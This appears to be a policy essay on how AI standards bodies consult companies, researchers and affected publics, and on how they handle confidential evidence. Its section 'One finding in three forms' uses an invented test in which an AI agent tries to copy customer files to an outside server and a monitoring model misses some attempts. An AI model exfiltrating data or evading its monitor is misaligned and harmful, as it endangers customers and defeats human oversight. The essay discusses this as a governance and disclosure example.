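Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, a US federal agency generally needs approval from the White House budget office before it puts identical questions to ten or more people or organisations outside the federal government within a year. The rule applies even if answering is voluntary or the agency hires a contractor to ask the questions. The agency normally has to publish its plan for 60 days of comment and then allow another 30 days when it sends the plan to the budget office, so clearance often takes six months or more.

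The rules exempt a general request for comments that an agency publishes in the Federal Register or a similar place, as long as people don't have to supply specific information about themselves, beyond what identifies them, to have their comments fully considered. CAISI could therefore ask the public 24 questions without clearance, but might have needed clearance to email the same questions to ten chosen companies. The law spares people paperwork, as intended, but it also pushes agencies towards a method that mostly reaches people who already follow their work.

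An agency can use the other methods legally. It can interview up to nine outsiders with the same questions, or run a Delphi panel of seven. ACUS notes that meetings don't trigger the Act if the agency isn't "circulating a structured set of inquiries", so a discussion is safer than a form that everyone fills in. Limiting a questionnaire to the leading laboratories may not avoid the Act, because the rules presume that a request to all or most of an industry reaches at least ten people. The Act doesn't apply to the European Commission, or to a private standards body acting on its own behalf.

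### Researchers' interests and obligations

FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems for testing AI models, shows how funding and secrecy can affect research. The research organisation Epoch AI released it in November 2024. OpenAI had paid for the work and could see most of the problems and solutions, but Epoch had agreed not to disclose this until OpenAI announced a new model that December. Some of the mathematicians who wrote problems didn't know about the arrangement. A committee that consulted Epoch about benchmarks in November would have had no reason to ask about it.

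Former laboratory employees may also be unable to speak freely. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise not to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. It dropped the practice after the news site Vox reported on it. Independent researchers usually have fewer formal restrictions, but a developer can close their accounts if a test breaks its terms of use.

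The consulting body should ask every researcher the same questions about their independence. Who has paid for your work in the past three years? Do you hold shares in an AI company? Which models can you use only with a developer's permission? Did anyone review your answer before you sent it? Is there anything relevant that you aren't free to discuss? Researchers can often answer the last question without revealing confidential information, but some agreements forbid them even to mention that the agreement exists. In those cases, the body may need a protected channel.

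Many of the people who have studied the newest models closely have ties to a laboratory, so excluding everyone with such ties would be a mistake. It is better to include them and check how much their answers change the result. If A, B and C in the Delphi example had laboratory funding, the organiser could remove them and recalculate the revised median, which would rise from 18% to 22.5%. This would show the committee that the choice of panel mattered, but it wouldn't prove that money had influenced A, B and C, since they might have had better access to the test.

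Researchers without industry money have interests too. They naturally think their own methods and findings are important. In the Princeton comment on AI 800-2, for example, researchers recommended attention to their own work. A committee can reasonably ask for the underlying data and for the name of a competent person who disagrees.

An association's reply can hide disagreement among its members, even when the association is open about who it represents. In *CCC and CRA Response to Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents*, Greenstadt, Taufer and colleagues (2026) replied to CAISI on behalf of the Computing Research Association, which has more than 270 academic and industrial member organisations. A single reply can't easily show whether a tenth of those members disagreed with it. The body can ask an association which points its members disputed, and invite the dissenters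 to write separately.

In meetings, the chair can collect written answers before anyone speaks, so that junior researchers commit to a view before hearing from famous ones. It also helps to ask everyone which widely accepted claim in their field they doubt. Some answers will be eccentric, but the body should still call back anyone who gives a specific reason and ask what evidence would settle the matter. Its summary should include the reason even if only one person gave it.

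## Consulting people affected by AI systems

Developers and researchers can often explain why a system failed, but they may never learn how the failure affected people outside the company. Those people are harder to find than engineers, and a standards body first has to decide who counts as affected.

### Who counts as affected

Nearly everyone is affected by AI systems they did not build, so a body working on a particular standard needs to ask more narrowly who could be harmed by a failure that the standard allows or makes harder to notice or correct.

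For a standard on AI agents, the answer would include:

- organisations whose computer systems an agent enters without permission, as happened several times in 2026
- workers who have to use agents, or whose employers use agents to monitor or replace them
- users who rely on what an agent tells them or does for them
- the whole public, because an agent might contribute to a rare disaster such as a long power cut

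A company that develops models can also be harmed by someone else's AI agent. The body should consult the company in both roles and record which role it is speaking in each time.

The definition of affected people has to include those whom nobody can identify in advance, such as people an agent might falsely report to the police. A standards body can define this group by its situation, as "anyone an agent could report to an authority", and then consult substitutes. It could talk to people whom police wrongly arrested after a mistaken face-recognition match, and to the defence lawyers who represent them. It could also ask a random sample of the public, since an agent could report any of them. All of these substitutes are imperfect. For example, the lawyers meet only people who got a lawyer.

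Consulting affected people is hardest when the harm is rare and severe. If AI has never helped anyone start an epidemic, for example, there are no victims to ask, although everyone is at risk. Survivors of other disasters, such as chemical accidents, can describe which warnings reached them and whether they trusted those warnings, but their experience doesn't show how likely an AI disaster is.

A body can't hear from everyone, so it also needs to decide whom to consult first. It should consider how bad the harm could be and whether people can avoid it or get a remedy. For example, prisoners can't avoid a program that advises the parole board, so they should have priority over shoppers who dislike one shop's chatbot and can go elsewhere.

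### Knowledge, a say and consent

Affected people may have a claim to be heard because they know about a harm, because they have a right to a say, or because someone wants to expose them to a risk. Organizations that run consultations often fail to distinguish these claims and then choose a method that suits only one.

People who have experienced a harm can provide evidence about it. Someone who spent three months getting a false debt removed from their credit record, for example, can explain why the complaint form didn't help. To find this evidence, a body should look for the people with the most relevant experience, however unusual they are, and interview them or meet them through a group they trust. A random sample works badly for this because it can easily miss them. If a harm has happened to one person in a thousand, a panel of 40 people chosen by lot has a 96% chance of including nobody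 it has affected.

As a matter of fairness, people who will live with a rule should have the right to argue about its priorities, even if they tell the committee nothing new. Everyone in the group should therefore have a reasonable chance to take part or to choose a representative. Open online exercises and membership organisations provide this better than a few interviews.

Consent is the most demanding claim. A surgeon asks for a patient's consent because the patient bears the risk, but a laboratory can't ask everyone in the world before it releases a model, and if each person had a veto, nobody could release anything. *From Clicks to Consensus* (2026), a paper on data governance, proposes that panels chosen by lot give consent collectively. Panels have an advantage over ordinary surveys because their members learn about the risk before they decide. But panel members have no authority to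 accept a danger on other people's behalf unless a legislature gives it to them. In an exploratory consultation, they can tell the body running it what conditions they would want before accepting a risk, but the body shouldn't describe that as the public's consent.

### Arnstein's ladder

Sherry Arnstein's 1969 paper "A Ladder of Citizen Participation" ranks forms of participation by how much power they give people. Arnstein had advised the US government on involving residents in programmes for poor neighbourhoods.

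| Rungs, from the bottom | Arnstein's name for the group | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Manipulation, 2. Therapy | Non-participation | Officials, who try to win people over or "cure" them of their objections |
| 3. Informing, 4. Consultation, 5. Placation | Tokenism | Officials, after telling people about a plan, asking for their views or giving them a few seats |
| 6. Partnership, 7. Delegated power, 8. Citizen control | Citizen power | Citizens and officials together, or mostly citizens |

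A non-committal consultation is on the fourth rung of the ladder, as is a public comment period on a finished draft. Asking earlier doesn't move it up, because the body still makes the whole decision. Early answers can influence more of that decision, but the ladder doesn't measure this. A body could reach the fifth rung by giving two members of the public seats on a committee of thirty, where the other members could outvote them. To reach the sixth, it would have to share the decision, for example by promising not to proceed without a panel's agreement. Sharing the decision would commit the body, so the consultation would no longer be exploratory.

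Arnstein called consultation a sham if officials offered nothing else with it, since people had no assurance that anyone would take their views into account. Her ranking of forms of participation by how much power they give people works very well when people are consulted because they have a right to a say. It works less well when they are consulted because they know about harms, since a nurse who reports a dangerous fault mainly wants someone to fix it and may not want to help run a committee.

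### What companies ask affected people

Asking companies what their users and the public have told them may not give a standards body these views, because most companies probably haven't asked the people who are furthest from the product. *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (Kallina, Bohné and Singh, 2025) compared official advice with company practice. It drew on 56 guidance documents from 29 organisations, none of them companies, a survey of 130 people who develop AI commercially, and interviews with ten of them. Of the 29 organisations, 26 recommended involving outsiders as a way to rebalance decision-making power.

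In the survey, 28% of the practitioners said their system affected the general public, but only 4% had involved the public in developing it. Similarly, 32% said it affected people who don't use it, such as job applicants sorted by a hiring system, but only 11% had involved such people. Typical end users had been involved by 58%. Practitioners who expected their system to affect a group weren't detectably more likely to involve that group, but only about five people reported any public involvement, so the test could easily have missed a difference.

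Companies also consulted people late. Eight of the ten interviewees said that outsiders mostly got involved once there was something to show them, and none had set a system's objectives together with the people it would affect. One described finding serious risks to a vulnerable group, but said that managers responded by worrying about bad press.

The interviewees were mostly men in the UK, and most of the survey respondents came from a website that pays people to take part in research. The recruitment notices mentioned stakeholder involvement, so they probably attracted people who care about it, and ordinary practice may be worse than the study found. A standards body can still ask a company what affected people have told it, as long as it also asks how many people the company spoke to, when, and whether any weren't customers.

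### Panels chosen by lot

A panel chosen by lot usually works like this:

1. The organiser writes to a large random sample of the population.
2. It draws the panel from those who volunteer, adjusting the odds so that the members resemble the population in age, education and so on.
3. The members read briefing papers and question experts who disagree with one another.
4. They discuss the question in small groups, with facilitators who stop a few people from dominating.
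5. They write their conclusions and vote on them.

The organiser should pay members for their time and cover travel and childcare. Otherwise the panel will lose people who can't afford to give up a weekend's wages.

Panels vary a lot in size. *From Clicks to Consensus* describes the smaller ones as having about 15 people and lasting one or two days. In 2023, around the time of the British government's AI Safety Summit, the campaign group Connected by Data convened 11 people as the People's Panel on AI. They attended public discussions and then wrote recommendations. In late 2024 a jury of 24 people considered AI in Irish healthcare, according to The Irish Times' *Regulator sought for artificial intelligence in health sector* (2025). They made 25 recommendations, including strong legislation.

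*Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (EPFL AI Center, 2026) describes how forty people were selected for a Swiss assembly in November 2025. The centre, part of a technical university in Lausanne, wrote to 7,000 people in French-speaking Switzerland. Of these, 734 answered a questionnaire and 177, about 2.5% of those invited, volunteered to take part for four days. University graduates made up 44% of those who answered and 49% of the volunteers, but 37.5% of the final forty, because the organisers had weighted the draw. The organisers balanced the panel by age, sex, education and politics, but not by interest in AI, so people with little interest in it could still have been scarce.

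Participants spent the first weekend learning about AI and listing issues. On the second, they reduced eight groups of issues to five and wrote 20 proposals. These include a federal AI office, an independent audit body, and more money for sports clubs, scouts and theatres to help people spend time together offline. Such funding is a reasonable answer to a question about AI and society, but a committee writing a standard on agents couldn't use it. A standards body should give its panel a narrower subject, such as what has to happen after an AI system makes a serious mistake, while still letting members say which mistakes matter.

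In the exit survey, participants rated the organisers as very neutral, and on average they felt more favourable towards AI than when they arrived. This may be because they had learned more about it. The choice of speakers may also have contributed, since the host was an AI research centre and one of its professors gave the main lectures.

Researchers at Stanford use a larger format called a deliberative poll. They ask a representative sample the same questions before and after it studies and discusses a subject. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes an October 2025 poll on Colorado's law on automated decisions, with 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado. The Lab compared them with control groups of 273 and 67, which can show whether opinions would have changed anyway but not whether the briefing was fair.

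A month later the Lab polled 503 people in the United States and India about AI agents. Six companies took part in the project, including Meta and Microsoft. According to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*, participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks. They were open to medical and financial uses with safeguards, such as requiring an agent to get approval before completing an action. These answers are close to what a panel can offer on consent to risk, since they describe when people would accept an agent's help. But one of the guiding questions in Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) was where users see the most value in agents. That question is useful to companies planning products, but it gives people harmed by someone else's agent little opportunity to raise their concerns.

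### Online opinion mapping

In online opinion mapping, people write short statements and vote on one another's. Software groups people who vote alike and looks for statements that appeal to more than one group. This is called bridging-based ranking, and it gives a different result from a simple count. Here is an invented example with a large group of 90 people and a small group of 10:

| Statement | Agree in large group | Agree in small group | Agree overall | Lowest share in either group |
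|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers should publish every safety test | 88 | 2 | 90% | 20% |
| An agent should ask before it spends my money | 72 | 8 | 80% | 80% |
| The voice assistant can't understand me since my stroke | 0 | 3 | 3% | 0% |

Publishing every test ranks first in a simple count of supporters. If the software instead ranks each statement by its support in the group that likes it least, asking before spending ranks first, because both groups want it. This keeps the small group from being outvoted every time. But the statement about the stroke ranks last under both methods, and it may be the only one describing a fault the committee didn't know about, so someone has to read the unpopular statements too.

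The best-known example in AI is Collective Constitutional AI, which Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, ran in 2023. About 1,000 Americans contributed 1,127 statements on how a chatbot should behave and cast 38,252 votes on them. Anthropic turned the points of agreement into a "constitution", a list of principles for training a model. It then trained one model on the public's constitution and another on its own. The two models did about equally well on language and mathematics tests, and the one trained on the public's constitution showed less bias on a standard test.

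In *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI*, Konya, Schirch and colleagues (2023) also used a language model to turn points of agreement into policy clauses, which experts and the public revised before a final vote. A body that wants to stay exploratory should stop before drafting clauses.

Opinion mapping is cheap per person and can reach thousands of people. Participants usually learn much less than panel members do, and they need internet access and some confidence in writing.

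### Sessions hosted by community groups

NIST's listening sessions depend on an outside host with the time and money to hold them. A standards body can largely solve this problem by paying the host. Public Voices in AI, a British research project, funded groups including Migrants' Rights Network and The Workers' Observatory to lead work with under-represented and negatively affected communities.

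The body and the host first agree on a few questions, and the host invites people it knows. One or two of the body's staff attend, mostly to listen. Someone takes notes without recording names and reads the main points back at the end so people can correct them. The body returns to share its findings before it publishes them. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, did something similar in a series of local discussions on AI and the public good. Its researchers drew up four expectations from what people had said, then worked on them with participants in a final workshop in March 2025.

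People will often tell a group they trust things they wouldn't put in a letter to a government agency. In the Swiss survey, 10% of respondents had high trust in technology companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 42% for the Swiss authorities. Who runs a consultation and who attends it therefore probably affect what people are willing to say.

The host also affects what the body hears. A migrants' organisation is likely to know many people who have had problems at the border and fewer who have had trouble with a bank, and it may have a campaign of its own. Using several hosts helps, but it still misses people who belong to no group. Hosted sessions are best for finding out what kinds of harm occur, and a body shouldn't use them to estimate how often those harms occur.

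### Representation by organisations

Panels and sessions end after a few days or weeks, but a standard may take years to write. Organisations can follow the text throughout. The EU funds four, none of which can vote, to represent interests that are usually weak in standards work: ANEC for consumers, the European Trade Union Confederation for workers, ECOS for the environment and Small Business Standards for small firms.

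An organisation invited to help develop standards may not have the staff to take part. In 2023 the Ada Lovelace Institute found that the time required, the complexity and opacity of the process, and the dominance of industry kept civil society groups out of European AI standards work. A company can send an engineer to a weekly meeting for two years as part of the job, while a small charity would have to take someone off its other work. More funding would solve only part of this, because new participants still have to learn the procedure and vocabulary before they can argue for a different clause.

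Representatives also have to choose which of their members' problems to raise. A consumer group may know a lot about misleading chatbots but little about people whom an AI system has wrongly flagged for benefit fraud. During an exploratory consultation, the body can ask each organisation how it reached its position, which members it asked and whose problems fall outside its work. It can then spend its money for panels and hosted sessions on hearing from the people these organisations missed.

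### The charge of participation without influence

Critics say that exercises like these make a decision look legitimate without changing it. Hollanek, Pi and colleagues (2025), in *The EU AI Act in Development Practice*, warn of "participation-washing", which can happen when companies promise to put stakeholders first but never define what that involves. *Lost in Translation* (2025) looked at how Australia, Colombia and the United States invited public comment on AI risks and policy, and found no constructive dialogue between citizens and policymakers in any of them. Kallina and colleagues cite a review of 80 articles, which found that most developers who involved outsiders in research projects didn't let them influence a system's core objectives.

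The EU Code of Practice is a more mixed case. In *The EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), WITNESS, a human rights group that works with video, welcomed the final text as more balanced than earlier drafts and thought it partly responded to civil society's demands. But the group was still concerned that private interests had come first, and criticised the closed meetings with industry.

The critics are largely correct about the right to a say. A body that keeps the whole decision to itself hasn't given anyone power, though photographs of a diverse panel in its report can suggest that it has. But cancelling the panel wouldn't stop companies from talking to officials, as they did about the American air pollution rules.

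It is best for decision-makers to promise participants only what they can deliver. In 2019 President Macron said he would pass on the proposals of France's citizens' convention on climate "without filter". When he later rejected some and his government weakened others, many of the 150 members felt betrayed. A more modest arrangement is to recruit a "committed audience", a decision-maker that agrees beforehand to respond. OpenAI took this role in the Collective Intelligence Project's *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization*, in which members of the public ranked AI risks, and the report includes the company's response. A response doesn't guarantee that participants influence decisions, but outsiders can compare it with what participants asked for.

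The effects of such exercises can also be small. The 2023 public exercise involved 1,000 people, and Anthropic credited it with one principle, on respect for disability rights, that it added to the constitution for its Claude models in 2024.

A standards body should consult people only if it can name at least one decision that their answers could change, and the person or committee that will make it. The political theorist Hélène Landemore goes much further in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), arguing for a citizens' assembly on the pace of AI development that is independent of both laboratories and governments. That would place citizens near the top of Arnstein's ladder if governments accepted the assembly's result, but a standards committee has no power to arrange that.

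### Whether lay people can judge technical safety

The other common objection is that people without training can't tell whether a model is safe. The Swiss assembly offers some support for this. Participants wanted a label that used a tamper-proof digital signature to prove that a person had created a work. A signature can show who signed a file and that nobody has altered it since, but someone could also sign a picture made by an AI system.

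The participants identified a real need, since people want to know whether a person made what they are looking at. But they chose a poor technical means of meeting it, as an engineer could quickly have pointed out. This suggests that lay people should say what they need and which risks they would accept, and experts should work out whether a given measure would meet those needs.

Some designs separate public judgement from technical evaluation. The *AI Social Readiness Advisory Label Report* from Nesta, an innovation charity, describes how 144 people in 18 small groups judged AI tools for British public services. Nesta intends their verdicts to be used alongside technical evaluations. *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) proposes that 100 Americans chosen by lot train for three months and then select, but not write, three constitutions for AI models. The US testing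 centre would check how models trained on each constitution behave, and federal agencies would buy only models that follow one of the three.

Many safety decisions also involve judgements that technical knowledge can't settle. For example, experts might estimate that a test misses about a third of serious faults in a system meant for an ambulance service. A panel of affected people couldn't make that estimate, but whether the service should use the system depends partly on what risks patients should have to accept, and engineers have no special authority on that.

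There is some evidence that panels can handle difficult material. *From Clicks to Consensus* reports research finding that panels deliberate well and that elites can't easily manipulate them through framing. Much of the practical experience comes from subjects such as abortion and climate policy, and may not carry over fully to AI, where experts disagree about the basic facts and most members arrive knowing little. This gives whoever writes the briefing a lot of influence. For the 2025 poll on agents, Stanford had academics and nonprofits, including the Center for Democracy & Technology, check the materials for balance. A standards body could do the same, and also let panel members call witnesses the organisers hadn't thought of.

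## Handling confidential information

A panel of patients can discuss an ambulance service's AI system in public, but the system's developer may refuse to show them how often it failed its tests. A standards body that wants such evidence has to promise some secrecy and decide who the evidence will be kept from and for how long.

### Reasons for secrecy

Laboratories withhold information for at least five reasons, which justify different amounts of secrecy.

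| Reason | From the public? | From rivals? | From the consulting body? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade secrets, such as a training method | Yes | Yes | Sometimes, since the body seldom needs the method itself |
| Details that would help an attacker | Yes, until developers have a fix | Often not, because rivals may have the same weakness | Only if the body can't store them safely |
| Unreleased products | Until release | Until release | Rarely |
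| Legal exposure | Sometimes | No | Sometimes, if the body can also punish the company |
| Embarrassment | No | No | No |

Legal exposure is the hardest confidentiality concern to address. If a company admits that it knew about a fault before the fault harmed people, those people can use the admission as evidence. It would be wrong for a consultation to help companies hide that evidence from a court. But if the body running the consultation is also the enforcement authority, a company that expects to be fined for its honesty will say less. The body can promise not to start an investigation based on a submission, if the law allows, but it can't promise that no court will order it to hand the submission over.

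Embarrassment doesn't justify secrecy, but the body may have to leave out a company's name to hear about a failure at all. Companies can also present an embarrassing result as a trade secret, so the body should ask for a reason for each passage a company wants to protect, rather than accept a single "confidential" stamp on a long document. Competition law also limits what rivals may tell one another, even if they are willing to share it.

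### American disclosure law

Under the Freedom of Information Act, anyone can request records from a US federal agency, subject to nine exemptions. Exemption 4 covers trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information that the agency obtained from someone outside the federal government. From 1974, when a company had been required to provide information, courts generally allowed the agency to withhold it under this exemption only with proof that its release would probably cause the company substantial competitive harm.

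The Supreme Court rejected that test in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). A South Dakota newspaper had asked the Department of Agriculture how much money each shop received through food stamps. A grocers' association fought the request and won. The Court held that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner normally keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. It didn't decide whether the assurance is always necessary.

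Under the Freedom of Information Act's exemption for confidential commercial information, a laboratory that gives NIST unpublished safety test results doesn't have to prove that rivals would profit from them. An embarrassing failure rate can get the same protection as commercially valuable results. A 2016 amendment to the Act allows agencies to withhold a record only if they reasonably foresee harm to an interest the exemption protects, or if another law forbids disclosure, but courts disagree about what counts as harm under this exemption.

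The exemption leaves several things unprotected:

- information the company has already published or doesn't normally keep private
- submissions made after the agency has said it will publish them, as CAISI did in its request on agents
- information that isn't commercial, a category in which a federal appeals court in 2025 put contractors' figures on the race and sex of their employees
- the agency's own analysis, unless it reveals what the company submitted or another exemption applies

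Exemption 4 also protects only against public requests. It doesn't stop Congress or a court from demanding a document. The Act doesn't apply to private standards committees, so a laboratory that sends evidence to one has to rely on a contract to keep it confidential.

### European disclosure law

Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires the Commission, national authorities and others involved in applying the Act to respect the confidentiality of information they obtain in this work. This protects trade secrets, source code, investigations and public security. Authorities may request only the data they strictly need to assess risks and use their powers, and must delete it when they no longer need it.

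A separate regulation from 2001 gives the public a right of access to documents that EU institutions hold, including those they receive from companies. An institution must refuse access if disclosure would undermine a company's commercial interests, unless there is an "overriding public interest in disclosure". Exemption 4 has no such public-interest exception. In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice found an overriding public interest in disclosing four harmonised standards on toy safety, which the Commission had refused to release. Those standards had legal effects on everyone, so it would be harder to establish the same interest in a company's test log, but a laboratory can't assume that its submission will stay secret.

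Article 78 also leaves authorities free to exchange information with one another and to issue warnings. The AI Office both consults laboratories and supervises them, and Article 78 does not stop it from using what it learned in a consultation when it enforces the Act. It is also doubtful whether the article covers the private experts on a standards committee, some of whom work for competitors of the laboratory being consulted.

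### Techniques for protected evidence

The body can ask companies to send a public summary with each confidential submission and give a reason for everything they have removed. Staff compare the two versions and return any summary that is too vague. Trade authorities already use such summaries when they investigate companies for exporting goods at unfairly low prices. Under World Trade Organization rules, the summary must permit "a reasonable understanding of the substance" of the evidence. If the company has no good reason for secrecy and still won't release a summary, the authority may disregard the evidence. Because the company writes the summary, staff may miss misleading emphasis, though they can catch false statements fairly easily.

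When several companies have similar evidence, an independent party, such as a university or an accounting firm, can combine it. That party signs a separate agreement with each company, checks that they are all counting the same thing, adds up the figures and deletes the originals. But if only two companies contribute, each can subtract its own figures from the total to find the other's. This is a real constraint because there are few laboratories. Totals also hide the exceptional case, which may be the one a committee most needs to know about.

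When evidence makes sense only in full, the body can arrange supervised reading, in which approved outsiders read a document in a room without phones or copying equipment, and staff check their notes before they leave. In 2016, German members of parliament could read draft texts of a planned EU–US trade agreement this way, but couldn't reveal what they had read. A researcher under the same restriction can tell the committee that a laboratory's reasoning is poor, but can't ask a colleague for help or explain the problem in public.

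Unattributed discussion protects the speaker while letting the information out. Under the Chatham House Rule, named after a British foreign policy institute, participants may use what they hear but may not reveal who said it or who was there. The rule costs almost nothing to apply, but if only three companies have built a certain kind of agent, listeners can make a good guess at who told a detailed story about one of them. Outsiders who doubt a story also have nobody to ask about it.

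Delayed publication suits information that is sensitive only for a limited time. Security researchers commonly give a software company 90 days to fix a flaw before they describe it in public. A standards body could set a release date when it accepts a confidential submission, so that the company that submitted it has to argue for an extension. Some AI weaknesses may still have no fix after 90 days, and prompt injection has lasted far longer than that. A delay can also outlast the comment period. If a committee publishes the evidence after it has settled the text, critics can only use it to argue for changes in the next revision.

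Current and former staff need the most protection. The body should let them make contact from a personal device, offer them independent legal advice before they hand anything over, and keep their names from the committee. An interviewer then looks for a document or a second witness to support the account, and removes details that would identify the source. Removing those details can make the evidence much less useful. For example, the body could safely publish "An employee saw a safety test fail", but readers would learn little without the test's name and date, which might narrow the source to a team of four.

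The law protects such witnesses less than they might expect. An American employee may disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official, but only to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The EU's whistleblower rules have covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. An exploratory consultation is mostly about problems that no rule covers yet, so someone who describes a worrying but lawful practice may have no protection under either law. The body should warn people about this before they speak. It could also ask laboratories to sign a public waiver that lets staff answer its questions, although employees might still worry that speaking would hurt their chances of promotion.

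### One finding in three forms

Suppose a laboratory sends a standards body this invented account in confidence, with the test log attached:

> In March we ran 400 trials in which our agent tried to copy customer files to an outside server. A monitoring model was supposed to stop it. The monitor missed 46 attempts, and in 38 of those the agent used the same method, which we describe in the annex. We changed the monitor and released the product eleven days later, as planned. We have not repeated the full test.

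The body's staff can count the misses in the log, question the engineer and perhaps rerun the test, but they can't see any tests that the laboratory chose not to send.

An independent party then combines this result with those of four other developers:

> Five developers reported 2,000 trials of monitors that check an agent's actions. The monitors missed 180 attempts, or 9%.

Readers can check the percentage, question whether the five tests were similar enough to combine, and compare 9% with their own results. But they have no way to know that the individual rates ran from 4% to 16%, or that one developer released a product without repeating its test. The independent party could add the range without naming anyone.

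The body also publishes a summary of the original submission:

A developer tested whether a monitor would stop an agent from copying files to an outside server. In several hundred trials, the monitor missed more than one attempt in ten. Our staff have read the test log. Most misses had the same cause, which we will describe once developers have had time to fix it. The developer changed the monitor and released the product without repeating the full test.

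Readers still can't count the misses or judge whether the trials were realistic. But an outside researcher could build a similar test and check whether the result is plausible, and anyone can argue that a standard should require developers to repeat a failed test before release. That is probably the most useful point in the submission, and it needs no secret detail. It appears in the summary but not in the aggregate, so a body that publishes only totals may lose the facts it wanted.

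### Whether outsiders can contest evidence they can't see

Critics of confidential evidence object that outsiders can't correct mistakes in it. If the trials in the example were far too easy, an independent researcher might have noticed at once, but the committee's staff might not. The techniques above reduce this problem but don't remove it.

American trade cases come closest to a solution. Lawyers for one side can read the other side's confidential evidence under a protective order, which forbids them to show it to their own clients. A standards body could similarly let a critic nominate an expert to read the confidential evidence and challenge it in a closed session. The critic would still have to trust the expert, but would at least have chosen that person.

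The objection is also stronger against secret rules than against secret evidence. A company may have a good reason to hide a test log, but hiding the criteria that officials use to judge the log is much harder to justify. Two American cases show the difference.

According to NIST, members of its AI Consortium sign cooperative research agreements with the agency. The federal law on such agreements bars NIST from disclosing a member's trade secrets or confidential commercial information, and lets it protect the results of joint research for up to five years. Members therefore already have considerable protection, yet besides the missing meeting records, FedScoop found that NIST hadn't shared the consortium's goals or accomplishments. One exception is the fairly detailed report on the 2025 workshop about monitoring.

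One of the consortium's six task groups works on chemical and biological security, where a careless summary could help an attacker. Two others work on documentation templates and the zero draft on testing, and NIST has invited public comment on both subjects. There seems to be little reason to keep the agenda of a meeting about templates secret. NIST could publish agendas and unattributed summaries for those two groups and be much more careful with the security group.

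The second case is the government's voluntary review of new AI models, which President Trump ordered officials to set up in June 2026. Under the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), developers can give the government access to a powerful model for up to 30 days before they release it to "trusted partners". The National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using a classified process to measure their ability to carry out cyberattacks. There is a reasonable argument for keeping the process classified, because a developer that knew the exact tests could train a model to score just below the threshold.

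Officials kept the rest of the framework secret too. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft before the 1 August deadline. A day later, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that, according to sources, the framework excluded open models and didn't clearly define "state-of-the-art" or a national security risk. Companies that hadn't been invited to the White House to review the framework didn't know what it contained. If the sources were right, an outside critic could quickly have pointed out the lack of clear definitions.

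The review is voluntary, but the government has other means of pressure. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reports that in June the government effectively took two Anthropic models off the market by subjecting them to export controls, then worked with the company on their security. A developer might therefore sensibly treat the criteria as nearly mandatory.

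In September, 28 organisations from across the political spectrum signed *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026). They accepted that the government might have to withhold some portions, but wanted it to publish the standards, requirements, structure and operational details. This is much less than full disclosure, and it wouldn't require any laboratory to reveal a test result. They also argued that sharing the framework only with the largest companies puts smaller and open-source laboratories at a disadvantage.

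Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) reports that the framework was still unpublished on 13 October. By then, according to Allen's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026), the campaign group Protect Democracy had sued for it under the Freedom of Information Act. On 30 October the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found. Protect Democracy posted the government's list of those records, which Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises. If the summary is accurate, officials used Exemption 4 to withhold 28 messages about trusted partners, because the names came from laboratories' confidential customer lists. To withhold the seven-page framework, they cited national security, a law on sharing cybersecurity information, and the protection of internal advice. So the government didn't claim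 that publishing the criteria would reveal any company's secrets.

A standards body can avoid this problem by always publishing its questions, its criteria and its reasons for accepting secrecy. It should also avoid basing a requirement on confidential evidence alone. If it has to do so, for instance because only one laboratory has seen a dangerous fault, it could give the requirement an expiry date. By that date, it would have to either publish enough evidence for others to test or justify the requirement again.

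### Embedded evaluators as witnesses

Scripps News reported that in September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside watchdogs inside AI companies. These watchdogs could help a consultation by confirming claims that people outside the company can't check. In the example, a watchdog could say whether the log matched the summary. More importantly, they might know whether the laboratory had run ten similar tests and submitted only one, which none of the other techniques can reliably reveal.

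An embedded evaluator would need continuing access to records and staff. They would also need permission to answer the standards body without the company's approval, since otherwise they would be closer to speaking for the company than giving independent evidence. The company could ask the evaluator to remove a trade secret from an answer, but the evaluator should be able to say publicly if the removal changed the meaning.

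Even a government body can currently lose access for reasons it doesn't control. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* cites reports that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from Britain's AI Security Institute until an American review was complete. The institute later tested Google's Gemini 4 Argon and other recent models. In the United States, the government's own testing centre has stopped publishing its research, according to AP, so it can currently do little to reassure the public about what laboratories tell it.

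Another difficulty is that an auditor who wants its contract renewed has a reason to be lenient with the company that hired it. The companies that signed the White House accord on AI safety agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* welcomes each company's freedom to choose its own auditor without government licensing, because this avoids the usual problems of licensing.

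An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that how auditors are chosen and paid affects what they report. Factories there normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Esther Duflo and three other economists randomly selected some factories to have auditors assigned to them at random. These auditors received fixed pay from a central fund, and some of their readings were checked. They were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much the random assignment alone contributed. The result may also apply less well to AI, because smoke is easier to measure than the safety of a model.

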